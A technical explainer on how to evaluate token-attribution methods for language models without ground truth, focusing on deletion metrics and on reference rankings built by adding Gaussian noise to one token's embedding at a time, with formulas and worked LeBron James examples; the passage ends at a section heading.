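# Evaluating token-attribution methods without ground truth: noise-based reference rankings and top-K overlap

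## What is a token-attribution score, and why is there nothing to check it against?

A token-attribution method gives each token, or piece of text, in a language model's input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to a particular output. Engineers use the scores to find out why a model made a mistake, or whether it relies on details that shouldn't matter, such as a person's gender. The many existing methods often give conflicting scores for the same model and sentence. Nobody knows the true contributions, so there is no right answer to check the scores against.

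Researchers therefore evaluate attribution methods against substitutes for ground truth. One substitute is a ranking made by adding random noise to one token at a time and ordering the tokens by how much the output changes. Whether this ranking should be treated as correct depends on what an attribution score is supposed to measure.

### From a prompt to a score

A capable language model completes the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" with "basketball". Before the model processes the text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokenizers would split "LeBron" in two, but for simplicity each word here counts as one token, so the prompt has n = 7 tokens.

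Every token has an input embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model, so the prompt becomes a sequence of vectors x = (x₁, …, x₇). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next. Layer after layer, the model updates the vector at each position. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks transform the result. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position (the position of "of") by an "unembedding" matrix. This yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

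$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_w(x)}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v(x)}}$$

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Together the probabilities form the next-token distribution, in which "basketball" should have the highest probability.

An attribution method explains a single number from this process, f(x), which may be the logit, the probability or the log-probability of "basketball". It returns seven scores, one for each token of the prompt. A token's contribution has no single value until someone chooses f. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, breaks down the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In one head, the tokens of the name added 0.397 to the logit of "basketball", and the tokens of the relation ("plays the sport of") added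 1.026. But the relation tokens added slightly more, 1.082, to the logit of "games". The head's total output still favored "basketball" over "games", 1.427 to 1.354, because of the name. The relation therefore contributed more than the name if f is the logit of "basketball", but less if f is that logit minus the logit of "games".

### Five families of methods

Gradient-based methods differentiate f with respect to each embedding and use either the gradient's size, ‖∇f‖, or its dot product with the embedding (gradient × input). A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be close to zero where a larger change would still move the output (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*). Integrated gradients, a common remedy, accumulates gradients along a straight line from a neutral "baseline" input to the real one, so its scores depend on the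 baseline.

Attention-based methods measure a token's importance using the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the positions before it. But information from different tokens blends as it moves up the layers, so a weight in a late layer no longer corresponds to a single input token. Attention rollout is meant to undo this blending by multiplying the weights across layers.

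Relevance propagation starts with the target's score at the output and passes it backward through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the components that produced it, using rules that keep the total constant, until the whole score is assigned to the input tokens.

Removal-based methods change the input and watch the output. The simplest is the leave-one-out score, the change in output when a single token disappears or a blank takes its place:

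$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

For the running example, this takes seven extra runs of the model, one without "LeBron", one without "James", and so on. A variant called ReAgent replaces the removed word with plausible alternatives, since a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Surrogate methods approximate the complicated model with a simple one. LIME, the best known, masks many random subsets of the tokens, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP also uses masked inputs, but it averages a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens, or over a sample of those subsets when there are too many.

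Two of these methods can give "LeBron" different scores without either being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the word's embedding, while a leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing the word.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution that gave nearly all its credit to "LeBron", "James" and "sport" would be plausible, meaning that most readers would find it convincing. It would be faithful only if the model actually relied on those tokens. The model might, for example, have favoured "basketball" after any mention of professional sport. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats faithfulness as the proper criterion for an attribution method, and most of the field agrees, at least in principle. However, faithfulness is much harder to measure than plausibility.

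One way to check an attribution method is to have people mark the words that justify an answer, then count how often the method picks the same words. This assumes that the model relies on the same words people do. Ju and colleagues tested that assumption with RACE, a large reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a document, a question and a list of possible answers. They trained a model based on BERT, an early language model, to 65.7% accuracy, then blanked out the questions and ran the trained model again. It kept its original prediction on 64.0% of the samples (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of the others). In most of these unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

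A person could hardly answer without the question, so an annotator would surely mark words in it as important. For many of these samples, though, a faithful attribution might give the question almost no credit, and the human labels would then count against it. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the question when it was there, because the document and the options may have held enough evidence on their own. The result is also old and comes from a small model, and the percentages do not carry over to the language models of 2026. The objection to human labels still holds despite these limitations, because it requires only that models sometimes reach their answers in ways that people would not.

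Ju and colleagues see some value in human labels. Most attribution methods don't use the annotations, so a match between scores and labels probably reflects something in the model. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because either the method described the model incorrectly or the model did not reason like a person.

### What researchers use instead

Researchers use four substitutes for ground truth: human labels, planted ground truth, deletion metrics and proxy gold standards. Human labels remain popular, but language models now sometimes produce them. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 test items by joining a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the supporting words, and the researchers kept the words that both had marked, though in places they call these tokens "human-annotated". The two annotators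 agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), so the labels are consistent, but they show what a reader would find relevant rather than what the tested model used.

The paper's main metric on these items is also hard to interpret. It scales the attribution scores to sum to 1, then subtracts the story's total from the science passage's total. If the scores are non-negative, the result cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for its own method on GPT-J. The published figures must involve some further scaling.

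The irrelevant story in those items comes close to planted ground truth, a test case built so that the tokens the model must rely on are known in advance. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) shows the limits of planting. It inserts irrelevant sentences into programming prompts, keeps the cases where the output stays the same, and checks that the inserted text scores near zero. The test can't check the scores for the original parts of the prompt, because their true contribution remains unknown.

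Deletion metrics need neither annotators nor specially built prompts. They remove tokens in the order in which an attribution method ranks them and record the fall in the model's score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets, defined the two standard versions. Let f(x) be the probability of the model's original output and r the set of tokens that the method ranks highest. Then:

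$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept. A good method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.80 on the full prompt, 0.15 without "LeBron" and "James", and 0.50 on those two tokens alone. A method that ranks the two names highest then has a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and a sufficiency of 0.30.

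Both figures depend on how many tokens count as "top". The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids the choice by averaging over many cut-offs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it for an ordering r of all n tokens as:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(x, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r_{1:k}})\right]$$

where r₁:ₖ stands for the first k tokens in the ordering. Removing tokens from the highest score down gives the averaged form of comprehensiveness, and removing them from the lowest score up gives the averaged form of sufficiency. Cut the procedure down to the deletion of one token and, as Ju and colleagues note, what remains is the leave-one-out score. A deletion metric is thus itself a kind of attribution method.

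DeYoung and colleagues used these measures to compare three kinds of token score, and found that plausibility and faithfulness can favor different methods. Attention weights agreed best with the human annotations on five of the seven datasets, but LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven. For film reviews, attention scored 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on agreement with people (where 1 is perfect), but 0.129 against 0.187 on comprehensiveness. Simple gradients also beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, even though they don't involve removing words. This suggests that LIME's advantage over attention did not come only from learning its scores by removing words, as the test does. The classifiers were of the BERT era or older, so the ranking of methods may have changed since.

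Even with the truth in hand, a deletion score can be misleading. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two linear models, small enough that anyone can work out the true attributions. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs their weighted sum:

| | True contributions | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
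| Model 2 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

For Model 1, removing inputs in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in total, and the average is 0.75. For Model 2 the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The attributions are perfect in both cases. Model 2 gets the better scores only because it concentrates its weight on one input. A comprehensiveness of 0.75 is therefore the best possible result for one model and a mediocre one for the other. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering could reach on that model and input:

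$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Finding the two limits exactly requires trying all n! orderings of the n tokens. The seven-token prompt has 5,040 orderings, but a paragraph has too many to try, so the limits for longer inputs come from an approximate search that keeps only the most promising orderings at each step.

Recent attribution papers rely heavily on deletion metrics. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its method by comprehensiveness, sufficiency, NAOPC and infidelity, a related measure of whether the scores predict the effect of random changes to the input. The test covers six models but only seven prompts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) replaces embeddings with zeros instead of deleting words, and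 one of its datasets consists of factual completions much like the LeBron James prompt. On that dataset, its method did best when only the top tokens were kept, but plain attention from the last layer did slightly better when the top tokens were zeroed (5.26 against 5.79, where lower is better).

*Noiser* (2025) departs further from the standard method by looking for the smallest share of top-ranked tokens from which a separate "judge" model can still produce the original output. But the judge may recover "basketball" from "LeBron" even if the original model didn't use the name.

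The remaining substitute is the proxy gold standard, a computed ranking used in place of the unknown true one. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) trains a network to imitate the attribution maps of existing methods, refers to those maps as "gold", and counts how many of the three highest-scored source tokens the imitation gets right. The word "gold" is harmless when the aim is to copy the maps, but it becomes a problem if a reader takes a match with them as a match with the model's real reasoning.

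The two meanings are easy to confuse. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, labels token removal "ground truth" in its table of methods and recommends it for validating the others. The same notes warn that removing tokens creates unnatural inputs, on which a model's behaviour "may not reflect normal operation". By contrast, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares the credit that different methods give to a repeated name, but states that no ground truth exists for this comparison and that a higher score does not mean a better method.

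The noise reference is also a proxy gold standard. Like the leave-one-out score, it comes from disturbing one token at a time and recording the change in output, but it changes only the token's embedding and keeps the token in the prompt.

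## How is a reference ranking built by adding noise to one token at a time?

Building a noise reference requires access to the model's embeddings, so it can't be done for models offered only through a text interface. It requires no training, gradients or human labels.

### The procedure

Take a prompt with embeddings x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a target token w, such as "basketball". The evaluator then does the following:

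1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the log-probability of w.
2. Draw a noise vector ε with as many entries as an embedding. Each entry usually comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Add ε to the embedding of token i and leave the other embeddings as they were.
4. Run the model again and record how much the log-probability of w has changed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, m times in all, and average the changes. The average is the token's reference score, rᵢ.
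6. Do the same for every other token, then sort the tokens by score, highest first.

If the evaluator ignores the direction of each change, the score is:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big|\log p(w \mid x) - \log p(w \mid x_1, \dots, x_i + \varepsilon_j, \dots, x_n)\Big|$$

A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. The procedure needs one pass for the clean prompt and m for each of the n tokens, or 1 + nm in total. With ten draws per token, that makes 71 passes for the seven-token LeBron James prompt and 20,001 for a 2,000-token document. The passes are independent, so a computer can process many at once. Most language models also process text strictly from left to right, so noise on one token can't affect earlier positions, and the evaluator can reuse the clean run's results for those positions.

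Computing gradients is still much faster. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on gradient-based attribution, reports that for a translation prompt on a single graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, took 0.027 seconds. At that speed, 71 forward passes in sequence would take about five seconds, while the one forward and one backward pass needed for the gradients take about a tenth of a second.

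Here are invented scores for the LeBron James prompt, as mean absolute changes in the log-probability of "basketball":

| Token | Mean absolute change | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron | 2.1 | 1 |
| James | 1.4 | 2 |
| professionally | 0.2 | 6 |
| plays | 0.5 | 4 |
| the | 0.1 | 7 |
| sport | 1.1 | 3 |
| of | 0.3 | 5 |

The reference's top 3 are "LeBron", "James" and "sport". If the clean prompt gave "basketball" a probability of 0.80, a fall of 2.1 in log-probability would lower it to about 0.10, while a fall of 0.1 would lower it to 0.72.

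### Origins in causal tracing

The noise step comes from causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model processes a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, could complete correctly. The LeBron James prompt comes from their collection.

Causal tracing compares three runs. The clean run gives the model the normal prompt and saves the model's internal vectors. The corrupted run adds noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject, here "LeBron James". The restored run keeps that noise but puts back the saved vector at one layer and position. If this brings back the right answer, that vector probably carried information about the subject.

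Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution three times as wide as the spread of the model's token embeddings, and repeated each run with ten noise samples. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the single most effective vector at the subject's last token raised it to 19.5%.

A noise reference keeps the corruption step of causal tracing and leaves out the restoration, but it adds noise to one token at a time. Causal tracing corrupts the whole subject at once, so we can't tell from the fall to 8.47% whether the first name or the surname mattered more, and it never tests the other words. The original experiments therefore support the idea that noise can remove information about a name, but they don't show that single-token noise ranks tokens correctly.

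Researchers added noise to embeddings before 2022, though often for other reasons. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) cites papers from 2018 and 2019 that used it to create extra training data. SmoothGrad (2017) averages gradients over noisy copies of an input to get a cleaner attribution map. A closer precedent may be NLIZE (2019), a visual tool cited in *Noiser* that probes language-inference models by perturbing them.

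Causal tracing is still used. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies it to numerical estimates, adding noise to the words that introduce an analyst to the model. Both papers keep the factor of three.

### How much noise to add

The scale of the noise matters more than any other setting. Too little noise hardly changes the output and leaves only tiny differences between tokens. Too much noise overwhelms every embedding and turns the test into a crude way of deleting words.

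A fixed scale, such as σ = 1 for every model, is the easiest to implement, but it is the hardest to justify because embedding lengths differ between models. A noise vector with d independent entries of standard deviation 1 has a length of about √d, which is 64 for an embedding with 4,096 entries. If the embedding's entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, its length is only about 1.3, so the noise would be about 50 times as long as the embedding. In a model whose embeddings have larger values, the same σ might have very little effect.

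Causal tracing avoids this by setting σ to a multiple of the embeddings' standard deviation, but researchers still have to choose which embeddings to measure. Meng and colleagues sampled tokens from a body of text, so common words counted more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses only the tokens that name the subjects of its facts. The two samples can give different standard deviations for the same model, so "three standard deviations" doesn't fully specify the noise.

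The method is also sensitive to the noise multiplier. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a model's internal values, report that noise slightly weaker than the original causal tracing level can fail because the model still recovers the right answer. They add that researchers had largely stopped using Gaussian noise by then, partly for this reason. Even at the usual level, noise can have little effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* limited extreme values in its results because the recovery formula divides by the change in output that the noise causes, and in some conditions that change was very small.

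This is a more serious problem for a ranking than for causal tracing. Someone tracing a fact can see that the corruption failed and increase the noise. In a noise reference, a small change could mean either that the token is unimportant, as the ranking assumes, or that the noise was too weak to hide it. One check is to build the ranking at several noise scales and see whether the top tokens stay the same.

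### Noiser: scaling the noise to the prediction

*Noiser* lets the model's own prediction set the scale. It draws a vector **n** whose entries have a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies it by a factor k. For each token, it looks for the largest k that leaves the prediction unchanged:

$$k_i = \max\{k : \text{the top prediction is still } w \text{ when } x_i \text{ becomes } x_i + k\mathbf{n}\}$$

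The search repeatedly halves the range of possible values for k. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1. The program first tries k = 0.5 on "LeBron". If the model no longer predicts "basketball", the limit must be lower, so the program tries 0.25. If the model still predicts "basketball" at 0.25, the program tries 0.375. Ten halvings narrow the range to 1/1,024, which matches the paper's reported accuracy of about 0.001.

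The result is one tolerance per token. "LeBron" might tolerate a factor of 0.04, "sport" 0.09 and "the" 1.00 (these numbers are invented too). *Noiser* then takes the smallest tolerance of any token, k_min, and applies that same factor to every token in turn. A token's score is the fall in the probability of the original prediction:

$$s_i = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid x_1, \dots, x_i + k_{\min}\mathbf{n}, \dots, x_n)$$

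In this example, every word would get noise with a factor of 0.04. That puts "LeBron" right at the threshold where the answer changes, but it should hardly affect "the".

The paper uses ten noise vectors to make the scores more consistent. If the search runs separately for each vector, every token needs ten search passes and one scoring pass per vector. The seven-token prompt then takes 771 passes, about eleven times as many as with a fixed scale.

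The halving search relies on the assumption that once noise is strong enough to change the prediction, stronger noise will not change it back. Nothing guarantees this in a neural network. If the prediction "basketball" disappears at a noise strength of 0.3, returns at 0.4 and disappears again at 0.6, the search may settle on either 0.3 or 0.6.

*Noiser* presents this procedure as an attribution method. It is tested against nine other methods and comes first on the paper's faithfulness scores. But a noise reference uses the same kind of computation, so a researcher could use *Noiser*'s output as a proxy gold standard, as long as *Noiser* is not also among the methods under test. It would agree with such a reference almost by construction.

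The paper also compares seven ways of setting k, using six models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The prompts are factual completions that each model gets right, between 661 and 875 of them depending on the model. The score is the logarithm of a ratio to random attributions, so zero means no better than random and higher is better:

| Scale factor k | Average score |
|---|---|
| Smallest tolerance of any token (k_min) | 1.81 |
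| Noise vector about 1 unit long | 1.72 |
| Random factor for each prompt | 1.21 |
| Each token's own tolerance | 1.17 |
| Largest entry of the noise vector about 1 | 1.09 |
| Largest tolerance of any token (k_max) | 1.09 |
| No scaling (k = 1) | 1.09 |

*Noiser* concludes that k_min "consistently" gives the highest scores, but this holds for only four of the six models. On both Gemma models, noise with a length of about one scored higher (1.72 against 1.44 on the smaller model and 2.79 against 2.18 on the larger). This method divides the noise by √d, so an evaluator can calculate the scale from the embedding size alone, without a search. It may be the better choice for a reference that has to cover thousands of prompts. The *Noiser* code offers a norm setting as a command-line option.

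The two rules at the bottom of the table, k_max and no scaling, score within 0.01 of each other on every model. This is probably because almost every prompt contains at least one word, perhaps "the", that can take the strongest noise in the search range without changing the prediction. The largest tolerance is then 1, which makes the two rules the same.

Limiting the largest entry to about 1 is a loose bound. With 4,096 entries, the expected largest entry is only about 4, so dividing by it leaves a vector about 16 units long, compared with one unit under the rule that limits total length. Weak noise seems to explain much of the difference between the top two rows and the rest.

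Setting each token's noise to that token's own tolerance also fails. *Noiser* suggests that such noise is still too aggressive, but it also removes the differences that a ranking needs. Every token receives enough noise to make "basketball" about as likely as its closest rival, so the probability falls by a similar amount for all tokens. The useful information is now in the tolerances, and an evaluator could simply rank the tokens from least to most tolerant.

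Using each token's own tolerance guarantees an unchanged prediction under the paper's definitions, although the paper also defends k_min as the only rule that does. This guarantee is stronger than the one for k_min, because the search tested each token at exactly its own tolerance.

Zhao and Aletras designed the test behind these scores as a softer version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Instead of deleting whole tokens, it sets random entries of each embedding to zero, at a rate that depends on the token's attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the result then depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, since a method with higher average scores keeps more of the input. A method that gave every token a score of 1 would do perfectly on both tests, because the sufficiency test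 would keep the whole input and the comprehensiveness test would remove all of it. Scaling rules produce probability drops of very different sizes, so the table may partly reflect the size of the scores. If the scores were not rescaled before the test, this should favor the rules that add the most noise. Those rules still scored worse, which is evidence for gentle noise, but rescaling could change the direction of the bias.

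### What kind of noise, and how many draws

Gaussian noise is the default, but Zhao and Aletras also considered multiplying each entry of the embedding by a random number and adding the result to the original, so that the noise scales with the size of the entry. They also note that the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise needs tuning. Without true importances to tune against, an evaluator might choose the σ that makes a favored method look best. Choosing σ before computing any attributions prevents this.

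Causal tracing and *Noiser* typically use ten draws, though neither shows that ten is enough. The precision of an average grows only with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error would take 40. Suppose the changes for each token have a standard deviation of 0.5 across draws. An average over ten draws then has a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between two tokens has one of about 0.22. In the invented ranking, "sport" leads fourth-placed "plays" by 0.6, nearly three standard errors, so the top 3 is fairly secure. "Plays" leads "of" by only 0.2, so the top 4 could easily change in a repeat of the experiment.

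Using the same noise vectors for every token makes the comparison a little fairer, since no token gets an unusually long vector by luck. The benefit is small because the length of a vector with 4,096 entries varies by only about 1% from draw to draw. Direction matters more, and the same direction can affect two tokens differently. For example, one vector could push "LeBron" toward another basketball player's name and "James" toward nothing recognizable.

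### How to measure the change in the output

The invented scores use the log-probability of "basketball". For a single draw in which every token's noise lowers the probability, probability and log-probability rank the tokens in the same order. Averaging over several draws can change that. Suppose "basketball" starts at 0.80. In two draws, noise on one token lowers it to 0.40 both times, while noise on another lowers it to 0.79 and then 0.05. The first token has the larger average fall in probability (0.40 against 0.38), but the second has the larger average fall in log-probability (1.39 against 0.69), because log-probability gives much more weight to occasional drops to very low probabilities.

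Heimersheim and Nanda describe the strengths and flaws of the common measures. Probability responds unevenly, so adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Log-probability responds more evenly but changes little when the model is nearly certain. If the noise lowers the logit of "basketball" by 2 while the others stay fixed, the log-probability falls by 1.43 from a starting probability of 0.50, but by only 0.06 from a starting probability of 0.99. On very easy prompts, therefore, even important words can have small scores, and random variation affects the ranking more.

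Their preferred measure is the difference between two logits, such as "basketball" minus "football", which measures only how strongly the model prefers one word to the other. Noise on "sport" might make the model unsure whether the next word names a sport at all, and so lower both logits equally. The log-probability of "basketball" would fall, but the logit difference would stay the same. Switching measures could therefore drop "sport" from the top 3, even with the same model and noise. They advise against measures such as whether the right answer still comes first, which don't detect a token's effect until it crosses a threshold. *Noiser* uses a threshold of this kind only to set the noise level, then measures the fall in probability.

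KL divergence compares the entire next-token distribution before and after the noise:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

Here p is the clean distribution, p′ is the noisy one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. KL divergence doesn't require a target word, so it is useful when several continuations are equally good. It also reflects changes that don't involve "basketball", such as a shift in probability from "football" to "tennis" among the less likely answers.

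That may matter less than it seems. Liu and colleagues tested methods that attribute the whole distribution, or the model's confidence, rather than one word. They scored each method by how much the right word's log-probability fell after deletion, which should favor methods that focus on that word. The whole-output methods still beat the best standard baseline in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with one inconclusive result and one loss. This was a test of gradient methods, but it suggests that rankings by KL divergence and by log-probability may often share their top tokens.

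Some tasks need other measures. *Trust, but Don't Verify* studies numerical estimates and records the expected first digit of the answer, so a shift from 7 to 8 counts for less than a shift from 7 to 2. When the output is longer than one token, the evaluator must also decide how to combine results across tokens. For generated biographies, *Noiser* evaluates each of ten new tokens separately and averages the results.

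### Whether the direction of the change counts

Adding noise to a word can raise or lower the probability of the target. If a word pointed toward another sport, adding noise to it would make "basketball" more likely. *Noiser* keeps the sign of the change, so such a word gets a negative score and falls to the bottom of the ranking. If words were ranked by absolute change, it could come near the top. Both methods are reasonable, but signed changes show which words supported the prediction, while absolute changes show which words affected it in either direction.

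The score also depends on whether we take absolute values before or after averaging. If noise on a token raises the log-probability by 0.3 in half the draws and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the signed changes average zero and the absolute changes average 0.3. Taking absolute values first detects tokens whose effect depends on the direction of the noise, but it also gives every token a positive score, even when its changes are only random variation. Averaging KL divergence does the same because KL divergence is never negative.

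An evaluator should use a signed reference for methods that give signed scores, such as gradient × input, and an absolute reference for methods that don't, such as gradient size. Comparing signed scores with an absolute reference would penalize a method for correctly giving a negative score to a word that made the prediction less likely.

### Which tokens to include

A model's input often contains tokens that the user didn't type. Many models add a start-of-sequence token, and chat models add markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some of these tokens act as "attention sinks", positions that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. For this reason, Liu and colleagues avoided using start and end tokens to replace deleted words.

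Noise on a token such as the start token might disturb the whole computation. If the start token had a score of 3.0 in the running example, the top 3 would become the start token, "LeBron" and "James", and "sport" would drop out. This ranking could accurately describe the model's sensitivity and still be useless to someone who wants to know which words mattered. Most evaluators will want to leave these tokens out, but they also need to remove them from the other methods' rankings so that both lists cover the same set of tokens.

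Words that span several tokens raise a similar problem. If the tokenizer splits "LeBron" into "Le" and "Bron", the evaluator can add noise to each piece separately and combine the scores. Suppose the pieces score 0.3 and 1.5. Their sum, 1.8, keeps "LeBron" in first place, but their average, 0.9, puts it third, behind "James" and "sport". Summing favors words with many pieces, and averaging favors words with few.

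The alternative is to add noise to all the pieces at once, as causal tracing does with a whole name. This prevents the model from recovering "LeBron" from a piece that is still intact. But it puts more noise into longer words, and the reference no longer changes one token at a time. Joint noise is probably better for comparing methods at the word level, since readers think of "LeBron" as a single word.

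### Has anyone graded other methods this way?

Researchers in this field have long used computed references. According to *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), they have often used gradients as the standard for faithfulness, following a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace. Published papers that evaluate other methods against a noise ranking are hard to find. Several papers are similar, but they use noise for another purpose or measure quality differently.

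Pramanik and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every embedding to test whether an attribution method's scores stay stable. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* uses the term "noise injection" for its planted sentences, such as one about zebras in a prompt about sorting functions. The infidelity measure that Shilpika and colleagues use also involves random disturbances but doesn't produce a reference ranking. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removes the five highest-scored parts of the input and records the fall in log-probability.

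*Jacobian Scopes* doesn't use a noise ranking either. Its mathematics includes random disturbances, but its experiments rely on deletion. Liu and colleagues replace the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with vectors of zeros and measure how far the right word's log-probability falls. They do this on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of story endings and one of German–English translations. They then repeat the test, replacing the zeros with a padding token, a filler that normally marks only empty space.

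The repeat shows that the choice of disturbance can change which method scores better. For the larger Gemma model on translations, integrated gradients beat Temperature Scope, one of the paper's own methods, by 1.34 to 0.99 when zeros replaced the tokens (a larger fall is better). With padding tokens, Temperature Scope did better, by 0.48 to 0.42. The rankings on the Llama and Qwen models were more stable. Noise is another way to disturb a token, and there is no reason to expect it always to favor the same methods as zeros or padding.

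There is therefore currently no standard method for building a noise reference. "We ranked tokens by their sensitivity to noise" could describe a ranking by the signed fall in probability at *Noiser*'s k_min or by the absolute change in log-probability at three standard deviations, and the two rankings could have different top 3 tokens.

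## What does the noise reference measure, and what does it miss?

If the noise is weak, a noise reference measures either how steep or how curved the model's output is around the real prompt, depending on how the evaluator records the output change. Neither is the same as a token's contribution, and a ranking based on either can leave out tokens that matter a lot in combination.

### The mathematics of small noise

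Suppose the evaluator adds a noise vector ε to the embedding of token i. Its entries are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For small noise, a Taylor expansion approximates the change in the output f:

$$\Delta f = f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\varepsilon,\dots,x_n)-f(x)\;\approx\; g_i\cdot\varepsilon+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}H_i\,\varepsilon$$

Here g_i is the gradient, the slope of f along each entry of the token's embedding. H_i is the token's block of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and describes how the slope changes (the curvature). Averages over the noise are easy to work out because each entry of ε averages 0, its square averages σ², and the product of two different entries averages 0.

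Squaring the slope term and averaging gives the mean squared change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta f)^2\big]\approx\sigma^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

A token scores high if f is steep around its embedding. The invented scores for the LeBron James prompt used the mean absolute change, which is about 0.80σ‖g_i‖ for Gaussian noise and so also ranks the tokens by ‖g_i‖.

In the signed average, the slope term disappears. Every noise vector that raises f has an equally likely opposite that lowers it by the same amount. Only the curvature remains:

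$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_i)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of f's second derivatives with respect to each entry of the embedding. A negative trace means that f curves downward on average, so noise tends to lower f. If f changes steeply but linearly with a token's embedding, the trace is zero, and the token's signed score is therefore about zero.

KL divergence has no slope term either. It is zero without noise and never negative, so the clean prompt lies at its minimum. Its average is:

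$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(F_i),\qquad \mathrm{tr}(F_i)=\sum_v p(v\mid x)\,\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log p(v\mid x)\big\rVert^2$$

F_i is the Fisher information, which describes how fast the whole next-token distribution changes as the embedding moves. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient of each word's log-probability, taken over the vocabulary and weighted by each word's probability. Liu and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for noise of a fixed length ℓ, which is ℓ²/(2d) times the trace for an embedding with d entries. Gaussian noise has a mean squared length of dσ², and substituting this for ℓ² gives the version above.

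If a model could choose between only two words, mean KL divergence and the mean squared change in log-probability would rank tokens identically. With a full vocabulary, the two rankings can differ, and a ranking by mean signed change can differ from both. Suppose noise of a on one token and b on another changes the output by 3a + b − 2b². With σ = 0.1, the mean squared changes are 0.09 and about 0.01, which ranks the first token higher, but the mean signed changes are 0 and −0.02, which ranks the second token higher.

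These formulas hold only while the higher-order terms stay small. An evaluator can check this by halving σ, which should halve the mean absolute change and reduce the mean signed change and the mean KL divergence to a quarter. Causal tracing uses noise of three standard deviations, which makes the noise vector about three times as long as a typical embedding if the embedding's entries average near zero. The formulas are at best a rough guide for noise that strong.

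### Two problems with signed scores

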